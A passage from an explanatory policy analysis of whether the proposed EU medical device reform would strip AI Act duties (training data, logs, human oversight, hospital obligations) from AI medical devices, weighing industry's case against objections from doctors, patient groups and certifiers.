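The narrow version is the Commission's power under Article 2(13) of the AI Act to limit duties where device law already imposes matching ones. It covers only duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. If the Commission used all its time, makers would know the result between November 2027 and February 2028. The maker of the ECG patch would need to apply to its notified body by July 2027, so it will probably have to prepare for the full set of duties before it knows the result.

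The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR and IVDR would move both regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Under Article 2(2) of the Act, high-risk systems related to Section B products are subject only to the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing and some final provisions, although rules on supervised test environments can also apply. The Act's other duties would no longer apply to medical devices unless device law restated them.

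The proposal would let the Commission add such requirements to the MDR later. When it did so for high-risk AI, it would have to "take into account" the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which cover matters such as data, logs and human oversight. The hospital's duties are in Section 3, so the Commission would not be obliged even to take them into account.

| AI Act duty | Counterpart in device law | Under Article 2(13) | After a move to Section B |
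|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Yes for health; no express duty on discrimination | Commission may limit it | Ends, but Commission must consider it in new AI rules |
| Data quality (Article 10) | No specific rules on training data | Hard to limit, because little is equivalent | Same as above |
| Logs and human oversight (Articles 12 and 14) | Only general rules on design and usability | Hard to limit | Same as above |
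| Quality management (Article 17) | Yes | Commission may limit it | Ends; the MDR's version remains |
| Hospital's duties (Article 26) | None in the MDR; some in national law | Stay | End |
| Notified body's access to training data (Article 43) | Power to demand further tests and evidence | Stays | Ends |

Makers would also lose Article 4a's permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, because Article 2(2) does not keep that provision for Section B products. A maker that wanted to compare the patch's results across ethnic groups would again depend on the GDPR's general exceptions.

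The move could also affect triage software that is a medical device. Article 2(2) removes duties only from systems that are high-risk through product law, so the AI Act's duties could still apply to this software if it is also high-risk as a listed use. If only the product-law route applies, as the MDCG holds, those duties would no longer apply to the software or the ECG patch.

### Where the reform stands

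Parliament first tried to make this change through the AI Omnibus. In March 2026 it voted to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) explains. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep parallel duties under the AI Act and device law, and prevailed. The industry association MedTech Europe then called the device-law revision "the critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns.

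The member states are less united than that outcome suggests. According to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several governments supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements into device law. Governments also questioned several of the proposed powers to change requirements without a full legislative procedure, and the Commission would use powers of this kind to replace the AI Act's rules.

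The health committee's version largely follows the Commission's and next goes to the full Parliament. In June, Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December.

The Council adopted its position on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies. The association welcomed some progress but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Its criticism suggests that the Council has moved closer to the Commission's position on AI since the spring.

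The reform is still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council have to agree on one text. If they do so before August 2028 and keep the move to Section B, the reform will remove most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices before they take effect.

### Industry's case: duplication, cost and delay

Industry's complaint about duplication is fair for quality management, technical documentation and health risks, but weak for training data, logs and the hospital's duties, where the MDR has few or no equivalent requirements. Article 2(13) fits this pattern well because it allows the Commission to remove a duty only where an equivalent exists.

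The cost figures do not isolate the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), a summary of the proposal, puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. That is about 2% of the European device market, which the Commission values at €170 billion. The estimate covers the whole reform, including certificates without an expiry date, fewer audits and digital paperwork, so it cannot show how much a maker would save by not having to document its training data. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, its targeted changes had no viable alternatives. That is hard to accept for the move to Section B, since Article 2(13) is an alternative.

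The argument about delay is stronger, because notified bodies will need another designation to assess high-risk AI after January 2028. Medical Device Network quotes the notified body DNV, which calls closer alignment of the two laws a "real opportunity" to streamline assessments. DNV also points out that capacity is already stretched and that harmonised standards are still emerging. Moving devices to Section B would remove the need for the extra designation. Postponing the duties again or extending the temporary permission would also shorten the queue, without abolishing the duties.

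MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that patients could still rely on robust requirements assessed over a product's whole life. This is largely true for health risks, since the maker of the patch would still need a clinical evaluation, a notified body's certificate and a system for reporting incidents. The reform would also make regular retraining easier by giving a legal basis to plans for future changes agreed with the notified body.

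### The objections from doctors, patient advocates and certifiers

Health Action International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, also argued in its statement on the AI Omnibus that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law later would not make up for this. Article 2(2) supports the first point for the AI Act, because the classification rule still applies without the duties. But the organisation gives too little weight to the duties that the MDR would continue to impose.

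The German Medical Association (2026) supports the reform's general aims but objects that the MDR has no concept of a deployer, so nobody would have an EU duty to assign competent people to oversee the software, check the input data or monitor the results. It also argues that the wording "take into account" would allow the Commission to weaken the requirements, and that rules this important belong in the regulation itself.

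The articles largely support this objection. German law already requires hospitals to use devices as intended and to have trained staff operate them, so patients in Munich would keep some protection, but the rules vary between countries. The association also warns that the AI Act could stop applying before the replacement rules take effect. The proposed provision allows the Commission to add AI requirements but sets no deadline for doing so.

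The TÜV companies have a commercial interest in more testing, but the proposal would reduce independent checks, as they fear. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies would review the technical documentation of one representative product from a group, a category or a manufacturer's entire range. They would no longer systematically review further samples after certification. Where there were no safety issues, they could audit a manufacturer every two years instead of every year, and they would make unannounced visits only for a specific reason. Under Section B, they would also lose their express right to the ECG patch's training data. The TÜV-Verband suggests reducing the checks and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. That would reward good manufacturers, but a start-up with its first AI product would have no such record.

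The reform could also make it harder for patients to collect compensation. The MDR requires manufacturers to have sufficient financial coverage for claims over defective devices, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company, and the proposal would delete this duty. The German Medical Association cites the scandal over defective breast implants made by the French company PIP, in which compulsory insurance compensated women in France but did not cover those in other countries. The EU's new product liability rules would let the Munich woman sue the maker of the patch, but they do not require the maker to be insured. If many patients sued a company with 200 employees after a faulty update, it might run out of money before it paid her claim.

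If legislators move devices to Section B, the German Medical Association wants them to first add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties for hospitals to the MDR. This would give industry the single set of rules it wants while keeping the duties that device law lacks. It would save makers less work than the Commission's version, because they would still have to document their training data and design the software for human oversight.
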